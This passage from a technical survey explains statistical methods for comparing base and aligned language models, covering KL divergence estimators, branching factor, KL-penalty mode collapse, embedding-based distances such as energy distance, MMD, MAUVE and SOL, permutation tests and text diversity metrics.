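A popular fix, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds b(y)/a(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages to zero under the aligned model as long as any answer with zero probability under the aligned model also has zero probability under the base model, and the sum for each answer is never negative. But the term is very large for an answer that is likely under the base model and extremely unlikely under the aligned model, and post-training on a contested question can make an answer's probabilities differ this much.

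Amini and colleagues prefer Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. Their estimator computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled answer, whereas the simple estimator uses only the sampled token. The models calculate these probabilities anyway, so this adds little computation. The new estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than the simple one's. In the stance example, it returns 0.92 every time.

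The estimators were tested on a small GPT-2 model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts.

| Estimator | Mean and standard deviation, one sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The last estimator roughly halves the variance, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. Schulman's correction did far worse than no correction. Its estimates were also too low, which the paper attributes to numerical instability.

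All of these estimators assume that the answers are sampled from the same probabilities used to score them, which is another reason to sample at temperature 1 without a top-p cutoff. Applying a cutoff to the base model as well could make the divergence infinite, since the aligned model may produce a token that the cutoff removes from the base model's distribution.

### Which tokens shift

Lin and colleagues did an early and influential study of where the base and aligned models differ. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 queries with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the query and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. A token was "unshifted" if the base model also ranked it first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

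On average, 77.7 percent of tokens were unshifted and another 14.5 percent were marginal. Across three base and tuned pairs from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, 5 to 7 percent of tokens were shifted. Many of these were openings, connectives and safety phrases, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The differences between the base and tuned models shrank later in the answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

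This is a reasonable reading for factual questions, such as the paper's example about the smallest breed of dog, but it works poorly for contested ones. If the base model gives "yes" 51 percent and the aligned model gives it 99 percent, both rank "yes" first and the token counts as unshifted, even though the probability of any other answer has fallen from 49 percent to 1 percent. The method also takes the opening of every answer from the aligned model. Once an answer has begun "There are strong arguments on both sides", the base model will probably favor the same next words, but that doesn't show how often it would have begun that way. "However" and "cannot" are also more than matters of style when the question is whether a model takes a side.

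In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) later tested whether a few assistant-like words can steer a base model into a narrow range of continuations. They let the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's later choices became much more predictable. The result supports the idea, but it doesn't show that the words are neutral in content, since an inserted word could also determine the answer's stance.

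### Entropy and the branching factor

KL divergence compares two models. Entropy, the average of −log p(y) over a model's own answers, measures how spread out one model is. Yang and colleagues convert it into a branching factor:

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the whole answer in nats and N is its length in tokens. The result is the effective number of next tokens that the model chooses between at each step. An even choice between two tokens gives 2, and a 99-to-1 choice gives 1.06. (Generative perplexity, which scores a model's samples under an outside model, is a different quantity and can't detect collapse, because one fluent answer repeated a hundred times scores well.)

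"How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon" estimates the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, from 50 answers per prompt. The answers were sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, mainly from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For short answers, the paper uses the entropy at each step. For long ones, it uses the average of −log p over the sampled tokens, which it shows approaches the same value as the answer gets longer. The aligned models' branching factors were generally two to five times lower than the base models', and at the start of an answer the drop could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

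The effect of each training stage varied by model. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3 percent, and DPO lowered it by 20.5 percent. For the 13B model, the reductions were 14.9 and 25.6 percent. In another publicly released series of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to about 2.17.

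Answer length complicates these comparisons because the branching factor usually falls as an answer proceeds, in both base and aligned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. Replacing a model's own opening with random tokens made the branching factor jump and then fall again. A model can therefore have a lower average just because it writes longer answers, so it is fairer to compare models at the same positions in their answers. Sampling settings also matter. On science questions at temperature 0.6, Llama 3 70B and its aligned version had almost the same branching factor, at 1.31 and 1.28.

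The branching factor also barely changes when a model's stance changes. Suppose a 200-token answer has a branching factor of 2, and therefore 200 bits of entropy, one of which comes from an even yes/no split. If the model stops answering no but otherwise stays the same, the branching factor falls from 2 to 1.993. If the model's phrasing became fixed instead, the branching factor could almost halve without changing the balance of views.

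### Why training with a KL penalty narrows a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses KL divergence, usually penalizing drift from a reference model b in proportion to KL(a‖b). The reference is often a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint rather than the base model, so a KL value from a training log may not include the changes made by supervised fine-tuning.

Write λ for the weight of the penalty, the inverse of the β in the earlier formula for the ideal end point. At that optimum, any two answers satisfy

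log[p(y₁) / p(y₂)] = log[b(y₁) / b(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / λ,

with natural logarithms. In the earlier example of equal starting shares and a reward gap of 0.1, β = 50 corresponds to λ = 0.02. The right-hand side is then 5, so the favoured answer takes 99.3 percent.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the reward gap to disagreement among people. The usual reward model sets the gap between two answers to the log odds that a rater prefers the first, so if 80 percent of raters prefer it, the gap is log 4. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1. At λ = 0.1, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the majority's answer gets 99.9999 percent of the probability. If only 55 percent of raters preferred it, it would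 still get 88 percent. At λ = 1, the optimum would match the raters' 80/20 split.

They blame the KL penalty for the narrowing. That is a confusing way to put it, because the formula shows that a heavier penalty keeps the optimum closer to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cause in reward maximisation itself, with the penalty merely pushing back. The more useful point in Slocum and colleagues' analysis is that the penalty combines two things:

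−KL(a‖b) = H(a) + Σ a(y) · log b(y).

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. With a single weight, increasing the reward for variety also pulls the model back toward the reference. The alternative is to give each term its own weight. In tests on an already instruction-tuned Mistral model, this method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of metrics. When DPO could also use other sampling methods, this method was best on six of the nine.

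*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to two common situations. When the penalty is very light, small reward gaps dominate. At λ = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by about 10⁴³. When the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the two answers keep their original ratio whatever the penalty, so training never makes a rare answer more likely relative to an equally good common one.

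GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the outcome depends mainly on the rewards, the reference probabilities and λ, whichever direction of KL is used as the penalty. Many people expect the direction to matter more. Textbooks describe KL(a‖b) as "mode-seeking", because it penalises a model only lightly for dropping some of the reference's answers, and KL(b‖a) as "mode-covering", because it penalises this heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target. Their formula for KL(b‖a) does favour the higher-reward answer less strongly. In the case above, with a gap of 0.1 and λ at 0.02, it gives that answer 91 percent instead of 99.3. At λ = 0.001, the other answer still gets about 0.5 percent, compared with almost zero under the usual penalty.

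The optimum never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero if the reference model gives it some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is no use to anyone sampling the model, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear. Relative to an even split, KL(a‖b) in such a case is 1 bit, while KL(b‖a) is about 71 bits.

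Real training also departs from the formula. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model equally for answering "1" or "2". The optimum would have kept the original ratio between the two answers, but in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up giving only one of them. Most runs settled on "1", which the model was more likely to give from the start. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common ways of adding an estimated KL penalty to the training code, including the one in the GRPO algorithm, push the model in a direction that does not match the intended penalty.

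The formula doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, although that stage produced the largest drop in several of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. Dierking and colleagues give a simpler ideal end point for fine-tuning on one fixed answer per prompt, in which the model puts all the probability on that answer.

### When a likelihood divergence answers a question about views

The chain rule can also separate views from wording. If every answer has exactly one stance, then

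KL over texts = KL over stances + average KL over wordings within a stance,

where the average follows the aligned model's stance shares. In the row of the first table with both changes, this is 20.92 = 0.92 + 20. Neither term can be negative, so the divergence between texts is an upper limit on the divergence between stances.

An upper limit on the KL divergence is informative when it is low. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) uses to bound how far a trained image generator can drift, implies that the share of answers taking any given stance can differ between the two models by at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. A divergence of 0.005 nats over whole answers therefore guarantees that no stance has gained or lost more than 5 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 percentage points and rules nothing out, and even the lightly tuned GPT-2 model in Amini and colleagues' test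 was well above 2 nats. The bound might be useful for comparing two neighbouring checkpoints, but hardly ever for comparing a base model with a finished assistant.

The other favourable case is a prompt whose only possible answers are the stances themselves. Dierking and colleagues restricted their models to the listed options of multiple-choice questions, where the KL divergence is a short sum that can be computed exactly. Greetings cannot affect the result, and both directions of the divergence describe views directly. But the option a model picks may not match what it writes freely. When they instructed their tuned models to take the side that training had disfavoured, some checkpoints no longer picked that side's option but could still argue for it in their own words.

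For free-form answers, the stance term has to come from coded samples. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, is easier to handle there because it stays finite when a stance disappears. An investigator who has both the stance term and the total divergence can report the fraction that comes from stance. Even a small fraction can reflect a large change in stance. For example, 0.92 bits is only 4 percent of 20.92 bits, but it represents the almost complete loss of one side of the question.

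## Measuring distance between two sets of answers with text embeddings

A likelihood divergence treats a new greeting and a change of opinion alike. The idea of an embedding distance is to weigh differences by meaning, so that rewording an answer counts for little. It needs only the answers themselves, so it also works on closed models that don't reveal their probabilities. (Whether a given embedding model registers the position an answer takes is something the investigator has to test separately.)

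The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn every answer from both models into a vector with the same embedding model.
2. For each prompt, compute a distance between the two sets of vectors, then average over prompts.
3. Compute the same distance between two batches from one model, to find the noise floor.
4. Test whether the distance between the models is larger than chance would produce.

### Energy distance

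The average distance between a base answer and an aligned answer, the obvious choice for step 2, can mislead. Suppose two base answers to a prompt are 0.32 apart on average, two aligned answers are 0.12 apart, and a base answer and an aligned answer are 0.30 apart. By this measure, two batches of answers from the base model would be 0.32 apart, which is farther than either batch would be from the aligned model's answers.

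Energy distance corrects for the spread within each model:

E = 2 · mean d(base, aligned) − mean d(base, base′) − mean d(aligned, aligned′).

In the example, this is 2(0.30) − 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.16. For two batches from the base model, it is 2(0.32) − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.

All three averages belong in the results, because different changes can produce the same energy distance. If both models had a spread of 0.32 and the cross-distance were 0.40, the energy distance would again be 0.16, although the aligned model would be as varied as the base model.

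### Maximum mean discrepancy and the choice of kernel

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does the same job with similarities instead of distances. A kernel k is a function that gives a high value to similar texts and a low value to different ones. Then

MMD² = mean k(base, base′) + mean k(aligned, aligned′) − 2 · mean k(base, aligned).

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that, for a broad class of distances, there is a kernel whose MMD² equals the energy distance up to a constant factor.

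The kernel determines which differences count. The simplest kernel equals 1 if two answers fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that serve AI agents, points out that MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the category frequencies. An investigator can therefore use the same formulas and tests on coded positions as on embeddings. For the invented voting models, MMD² with this kernel is 0.59 between the base model and version A, and 0.71 between the base model and version B.

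For embeddings, the usual choice is cosine distance, which is 1 − x · y for vectors of length 1. Substituting it into the energy distance makes nearly everything cancel:

E = ‖mean base vector − mean aligned vector‖².

With cosine distance, the statistic compares only the average embeddings of the two sets. Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose half the base answers have embedding e₁ and half have −e₁, while half the aligned answers have e₂ and half have −e₂. Both averages are zero, so the statistic is zero even though the models share no answers.

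A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), fixes this. It is characteristic, meaning its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Energy distance with ordinary Euclidean distance also works. The table compares the three measures on this example and on two changes that resemble those in the voting models, with "yes" and "no" placed 30 degrees to either side of a middle position.

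| Base answers | Aligned answers | Energy distance, cosine | Energy distance, Euclidean | MMD², Gaussian (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half e₁, half −e₁ | Half e₂, half −e₂ | 0 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Half yes, half no | All in the middle | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Half yes, half no | All yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The second row shows a problem for contested questions. When middle-ground answers replace outright yes and no answers, the average hardly moves, and the cosine version is close to zero. The other two measures are about as large as they are for a move to all yes.

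The result also depends on the width σ of the Gaussian kernel. At σ = 10, the first row falls from 0.96 to 0.0001, because a very wide kernel behaves like cosine distance. With a very narrow kernel, only near-identical texts count as similar. A common choice for σ is the median distance between answers. The investigator should fix σ before comparing the models, or use Euclidean energy distance, which has no width to set.

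### The noise floor

Two batches from one model always differ a little, and part of the measured difference can come from the formula. The averages within each model must leave out pairs of an answer with itself, since their distance is always zero. With ten answers per model, including these self-pairs lowers each within-model average by 10%. Two base batches from the first example would then score 0.064 on average instead of zero, and the two models would score 0.204 instead of 0.16. Published formulas can get this wrong. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a genomics paper, calls its MMD estimator unbiased but prints a version that includes the self-pairs.

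Without self-pairs, the distance estimates are correct on average but still vary from sample to sample, and they can be negative when two models are similar. To measure this variation, an investigator can draw twice as many answers per prompt from the base model as the real comparison uses, randomly split each prompt's answers into equal halves many times, and record the mean and 95th percentile of the distances between halves. These values are the base model's noise floor. The investigator needs to measure the aligned model's floor separately, because the floor is higher for a model with more varied answers and exactly zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

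### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the answers in one set would have to move to coincide with the other set. When the two sets are the same size, a program finds it by pairing each answer in one set with a different answer in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. In the example with e₁ and e₂, every base answer is 1.41 away from every aligned answer, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.41. Researchers can also split the distance into a fidelity part and a diversity part.

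Wasserstein distance overestimates the difference between two sets of answers when the samples are small. Suppose a base model gives ten kinds of answer equally often, and any two kinds are a distance of 1 apart. Two batches of ten answers from this model will contain different mixes of these kinds by chance, and the Wasserstein distance between them averages 0.50, out of a maximum of 1. With 5,000 answers in each batch, it averages 0.02. Averaging over hundreds of prompts won't lower the 0.50, because the estimate is too high on every prompt. Energy distance averages zero at either sample size if it leaves out pairs that match an answer with itself.

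Subtracting the floor doesn't solve the problem. If the aligned model always gave one of the ten kinds, the true distance would be 0.90, and the distance between batches of ten would also average 0.90. Subtracting the 0.50 floor would leave 0.40, less than half the true distance.

### Classifier tests

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) instead trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The investigator labels each answer with the model that wrote it, trains the classifier on some of the answers, and measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of answers from each model, no classifier can beat 50 percent on average if the two distributions are equal, and the best possible accuracy in general is (1 + total variation distance) / 2. The best classifier using only each answer's position would therefore score 82 percent when comparing version A of the voting model with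 the base model, and 85 percent when comparing version B with the base model.

Real classifiers use the whole text, so if the aligned model opens every answer with a greeting, accuracy will be close to 100 percent whether or not the positions have changed, and further changes can barely raise it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two other drawbacks. The test can't use the whole sample to compute its result, and accuracy moves in steps, which makes small differences harder to detect. With 20 held-out answers, for example, the classifier has to get at least 15 right for a test at the 5 percent level to reject equality.

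The method is more useful as a diagnostic, because an investigator can identify the features the classifier relies on, remove them and retrain it. The held-out answers should come from prompts the classifier has not seen, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, wanted a single score for how closely machine text resembles human text. They identified two kinds of error: the model writes things that people hardly ever would, or it fails to write things that people do. The two directions of KL divergence measure these errors, but either can be infinite. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both distributions with a mixture of the two:

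1. Embed each text with GPT-2 Large, an older language model, using its internal vector at the last token.
2. Sort the vectors from both sets together into k clusters of nearby vectors.
3. Count the share of each set in each cluster. Call the shares P for the human texts and Q for the model's texts.
4. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and compute KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R).
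5. Turn each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c · KL), where c is a fixed constant. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point.
6. Repeat for many values of λ and take the area under the resulting curve.

A score of 1 means the two sets fill the clusters in the same proportions. If the human texts split evenly between two clusters and the model's texts all fall in the first, λ = 0.5 and c = 1 give the point (0.75, 0.87).

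The score depends heavily on the number of clusters. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) uses 500 by default and adds half a text to every count, so that no cluster is empty. Another common rule is one cluster for every ten texts. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival metric, tested this rule on a diffusion language model, which produces text by gradually removing noise. MAUVE kept falling as the sample grew and had not settled at 5,000 texts. With a fixed number of clusters and two sets of real text, it rose toward 1. Pillutla and colleagues had reported that MAUVE can be highly robust to such choices. Both findings could hold if the ranking of models stays the same while the scores change, but scores from studies with different sample sizes or cluster counts are not comparable.

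MAUVE scores also barely changed when Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens early in the texts with random ones. The vector at the last token can in principle reflect the whole text, but it mostly reflects the end. They also computed a version of Wasserstein distance on the same kind of vectors. Replacing ten tokens at the start of each text raised the distance from 0.97 to 2.55, whereas replacing ten at the end raised it to 23.92. In another comparison, removing the last eight tokens from every text shrank the MAUVE gap between two models from 0.168 to 0.024.

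This flaw is serious for contested questions because an answer often gives its position in its first words, where MAUVE is least sensitive. An aligned model's stock closing sentence could affect the score more than a yes or a no. Averaging the vectors over all tokens removes the bias toward the end, but inserting one meaningless marker for every ten words lowered the averaged version's score from 0.97 to 0.06, so the score could hardly fall any further for worse text.

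### Generative perplexity and SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues released SOL, short for sliced optimal transport for language, in October 2026. Their main concern was that researchers who build diffusion language models often evaluate them with two numbers. Generative perplexity is

exp(−average log-probability per token),

where a fixed reference model supplies the probabilities and a lower value is supposed to be better. Token entropy measures how evenly each text spreads over the words it uses, averaged over texts.

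Both numbers score each text on its own and then average, so neither measures whether the texts differ from one another. A model can even improve its generative perplexity just by becoming less varied, because the average of −log p under the reference model, setting aside the division by length, equals the entropy of the tested model plus its KL divergence from the reference. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) is about how to game the metric. The metric is also biased toward the reference model. With GPT-2 Large as the reference, GPT-2 Large scored 7.5, better than the larger GPT-2 XL at 8.5.

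To demonstrate the problem, Kornhardt and colleagues took two separate sets of 3,000 web texts and gradually replaced the texts in one set with copies of a single text until only that text remained. Token entropy stayed near 5.437 throughout and generative perplexity even improved, from 14.1 to 8.9, while SOL rose sharply.

SOL avoids compressing a text into a single vector. It keeps the encoder's vectors for all the tokens, so each text becomes a cloud of points, and it compares the two sets of clouds as follows:

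1. Pick a random direction, project every point in a cloud onto it, and sort the resulting numbers.
2. Combine the sorted numbers into one number with a random set of weights. Each text is now a single number.
3. Sort the numbers for the two sets of texts and compute the Wasserstein distance between them. In one dimension this takes only sorting.
4. Repeat with many directions and weights (1,024 of each by default) and combine the results.

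If the encoder gives every text a different last-token vector, the exact SOL distance is zero only when the two sets are the same.

A rise in SOL can reflect changes other than a loss of variety. In another test, the reference set was an even mix of world news and sports. SOL rose when the researchers removed the sports articles, and it also rose when they added articles on business and technology. The experiment with copied texts could isolate the effect of collapse because nothing else had changed. An aligned model also differs from its base model in tone, length and format, and SOL combines these differences with any loss of variety.

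Another argument for SOL over MAUVE is its agreement with human judges. Pillutla and colleagues asked people to compare texts from eight versions of GPT-2 (four sizes, each with two sampling methods) and say which was more human-like, interesting or sensible. Kornhardt and colleagues generated new texts from the same eight versions and checked how well each metric reproduced the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the metric and the human judges ranked the versions in the same order. The table gives the lowest correlation after Kornhardt and colleagues shifted each version's score up or down by one standard deviation. Dream is a more recent encoder that reads text in both directions.

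| Criterion | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large encoder | SOL, GPT-2 Large encoder | MAUVE, Dream encoder | SOL, Dream encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| Interesting | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Sensible | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.905 |

These differences are small. With eight versions, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.024, which is the gap between MAUVE and SOL on "human-like" with the GPT-2 encoder. The table uses texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but the judges had seen at most 256. The paper claims that SOL did better with every encoder at 256 tokens, but its results put MAUVE ahead on "interesting" with an OLMo 2 encoder, at 0.786 to 0.762. The judges rated the quality of GPT-2's writing, so the result doesn't show whether either metric can track a change in views.

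SOL has its own position bias. With GPT-2 Large as the encoder, shuffling some tokens at the start of each text raised SOL from 0.224 to 0.340, while the same shuffling at the end raised it only to 0.226. Changing a token in GPT-2 Large also changes the vectors of all later tokens, so shuffling at the start affects more vectors. With Dream as the encoder, the two effects were about equal, which is why Kornhardt and colleagues recommend it.

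They advise against embedding models used for search, because these respond weakly to small corruptions in the text. Shuffling 1 percent of the words raised the squared SOL distance by 46 percent with GPT-2 Large but by only 2 to 6 percent with three such models. This may be an advantage in a study of contested questions, because an investigator who wants to know which arguments a model makes would prefer a metric that ignores slightly scrambled word order.

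### Five thousand texts or ten answers

Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts for each task, and Kornhardt and colleagues recommend 5,000 per set, but studies of base and aligned models usually have 10 to 20 answers per prompt. With one cluster for every ten texts, MAUVE would put ten answers from each model into a single cluster and score 1 whatever the answers contained. SOL doesn't use clusters, but its last step computes a Wasserstein distance, which is overestimated in small samples.

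Pooling ten answers to each of 500 prompts would provide 5,000 texts, but the pooled score could miss a loss of variety within each prompt because texts on the same topic tend to cluster. If each prompt's answers formed their own cluster, MAUVE would be 1 even if the aligned model always gave the same answer to a given prompt.

For the usual study design, the best choice is Euclidean energy distance or Gaussian MMD, computed for each prompt, excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, and then averaged across prompts. A single prompt's estimate from ten answers is noisy, but the errors average out over a few hundred prompts. MAUVE and SOL suit the separate question of whether the whole collection of outputs has changed.

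### The permutation test

If two models have the same response distribution, it makes no difference which model's name is on which answer. A permutation test uses this fact:

1. Compute the distance for each prompt and average over prompts.
2. For each prompt, mix the answers from the two models and randomly relabel half as base and half as aligned.
3. Recompute the average distance with the new labels.
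4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count how many of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why the test is valid even in small samples. If the distributions are equal, every relabelling is as likely as the original, so a test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejects equality at most 5 percent of the time. Adding 1 in step 5 counts the original labelling among the possibilities and prevents a p-value of zero.

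The shuffling has to stay within each prompt. Shuffling all the answers together could give one side 14 answers to a prompt and the other 6, an imbalance that can't occur in the original data, where each model answers every prompt ten times. When a prompt has several wordings, the shuffling should stay within each wording too.

Very small batches limit how low the p-value can be on a single prompt. Three answers from each model can be relabelled in only 20 ways, and swapping all the labels leaves the distance unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Combining prompts removes this limit, but the result still applies only to the prompts in the study. A claim about contested questions in general also needs the interval from resampling whole prompts.

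### Why significance is not enough

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) used a test of this kind to check whether companies that offer access to an open model are running the model they advertise. A provider might compress the model to save money, or add a watermark, without telling its users.

Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel that works directly on text, counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. In simulations, they used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, and drew an average of 10 continuations per prompt from each model, each up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. They compared five instruction-tuned models with compressed and watermarked versions of themselves, and repeated this for ten sets of prompts. The median power was 77.4 percent, so the test detected a typical alteration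 about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression.

Like cosine distance, this kernel can miss differences between two sets of answers. If one model writes "A A" or "B B" equally often and another writes "A B" or "B A" equally often, both use each token half the time at each position, so the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because kernels that can detect every difference needed far more samples. When they audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11.

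The same sensitivity makes the test nearly useless as evidence that post-training mattered. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It also detected almost every model swap in every simulation. The only exceptions were swaps between Llama models, which it detected about three times in four.

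Post-training usually involves far more than 42 steps and changes the format of nearly every answer, so a significant difference between a base model and its aligned version is almost certain. A p-value of 0.001 shows only that the two distributions differ. It would be just as small whether the aligned model had added a new greeting or stopped presenting one side of an argument. A non-significant result would be more surprising, and the first explanation to check would be too few samples.

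Gao and colleagues also used MMD as an effect size. The version of Llama 3 8B served by one provider, Perplexity, had an MMD of 0.03 from the original. For comparison, the MMD between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same task was also 0.03, so by this measure the provider's changes made about as much difference as switching to another company's model.

A comparison of base and aligned models needs similar reference distances, all computed with the same metric and the same number of answers. The most useful are the noise floor and the distances between two late pretraining checkpoints, between base models from two developers, and between one model's answers to two wordings of a question. The string kernel is a poor choice for this purpose because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later token out of position.

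Dividing energy distance by twice the cross-distance puts it on a scale from 0, when the distributions are equal, to 1, when each model always repeats a single answer and the two models' answers differ. The first example comes to 0.16 / 0.60, or about 0.27. That would be a large change if rewording the question gave only 0.02, but not if it gave 0.25.

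## Measuring how varied each model's answers are

In the first energy-distance example, two base answers to a prompt were 0.32 apart on average, and two aligned answers were 0.12 apart. Each average is a diversity metric, which measures how much one model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. Other diversity metrics compare the words in the answers, the logical relations between answers, or the kinds of answer they fall into.

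### Wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A standard lexical metric, distinct-n, is

distinct-n = N / C,

where N is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers and C is the total number. Longer answers score lower because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) tries to correct this. It divides the number of different tokens by the number that C random draws would produce from a vocabulary of V equally likely tokens:

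EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C]).

With a vocabulary of 1,000, 400 random draws contain 330 different tokens on average, and 4,000 draws contain 982. Distinct-1 therefore falls from 0.82 to 0.25, while EAD stays at 1. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) reports the same pattern in several collections of dialogue and social media text, where the distinct score fell roughly linearly with length and EAD stayed level.

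The correction does very little for ten answers to one prompt. Suppose ten short answers contain 400 tokens, 200 of them different, and ten long answers contain 4,000 tokens, 1,000 of them different. Distinct-1 is 0.50 for the short answers and 0.25 for the long ones. With Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, EAD is 0.50 and 0.27. When C is far smaller than V, almost every random draw would be a new token, so the expected number of different tokens is close to C and EAD is close to distinct-1. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAD length-independent, but we can't assume that when comparing short base answers with long aligned ones.

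Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU takes the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a reference text, for n from 1 to 4, and combines the four shares into a geometric mean, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU uses a model's other answers as the references:

Self-BLEU = mean over answers of BLEU(answer, the other answers).

A high value means little variety. Without smoothing, an answer that shares no four-token phrase with the others scores zero.

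Compression gives a faster measure of repetition. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies, so the compression ratio,

CR = original size / compressed size,

is higher for repetitive text. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, use this formula, although their prose describes the ratio the other way up, so it's worth checking the direction of any published value. Gzip also looks back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English. In a large pooled file it can't match the last answer with the first.

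Shaib and colleagues computed these and other scores on 500 news articles from each of two datasets and on summaries by six instruction-tuned models. Length strongly affects the scores, as the human-written texts from one dataset show. Their n-gram diversity score is the sum of distinct-1 through distinct-4, so its maximum is 4.

| Human-written text | Average length (words) | Compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-BLEU |
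|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.003 |
| First three sentences of the articles | 76 | 2.37 | 3.04 | 0 |
| Reference summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 3.16 | 0 |

By the first two metrics, the articles are less varied than their own opening sentences. Self-BLEU had a low correlation with length.

To control for length, the researchers then cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, which changed the order of the models. StableLM had been the most repetitive, with a compression ratio of 2.72, but its ratio fell to 2.39. Llama 2's rose from 2.54 to 2.96, making it the most repetitive by a wide margin. One likely reason is that truncation keeps the start of each text, where chat models often put a stock sentence. Anyone who truncates answers should therefore repeat the calculation without such openings.

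### Average embedding distance

The usual semantic metric is the average cosine distance between two different answers from the same model, which is also the term that energy distance subtracts for each model. Its expected value doesn't depend on the number of answers sampled, which is true of few other diversity metrics. But it becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a model gives m wholly dissimilar kinds of answer equally often, the average distance is 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94.

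Two models can also have the same average distance between answers even if they combine features differently. Suppose answers on compulsory voting vary in position (yes or no) and main argument (turnout or liberty), and each difference adds 0.5 to the distance between two answers. One model gives only "yes, because of turnout" and "no, because of liberty", half the time each. Another gives all four combinations equally often. Two random answers are 0.5 apart on average for both models.

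### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that separates these two models. Ecologists express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species, which equals the actual number when all species are equally common and is lower when a few dominate. The Vendi score does the same for answers:

1. Choose a kernel that gives every answer a similarity of 1 with itself.
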